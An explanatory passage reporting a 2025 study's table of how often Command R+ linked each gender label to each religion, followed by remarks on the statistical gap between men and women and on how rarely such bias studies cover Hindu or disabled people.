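*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often the model Command R+ associated each gender with each religion, based on 50 responses per gender label.

| Gender label | Christian | No religion | Buddhist | Muslim | Hindu or Jewish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Female | 62% | 34% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral | 76% | 18% | 4% | 2% | 0% |

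The difference between men and women is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the model makes the same assumptions in other tasks, part of an apparent gender gap could be due to religion.

None of the 150 responses described a Hindu person. The model might rarely describe a Hindu woman unprompted, so a tester would have to name the religion to study how the model treats her. These studies pair religion with gender, race, age or nationality, but not with disability. Magee and colleagues, who tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo in 2021, are still among the few researchers to have prompted models to write about a blind Hindu woman.
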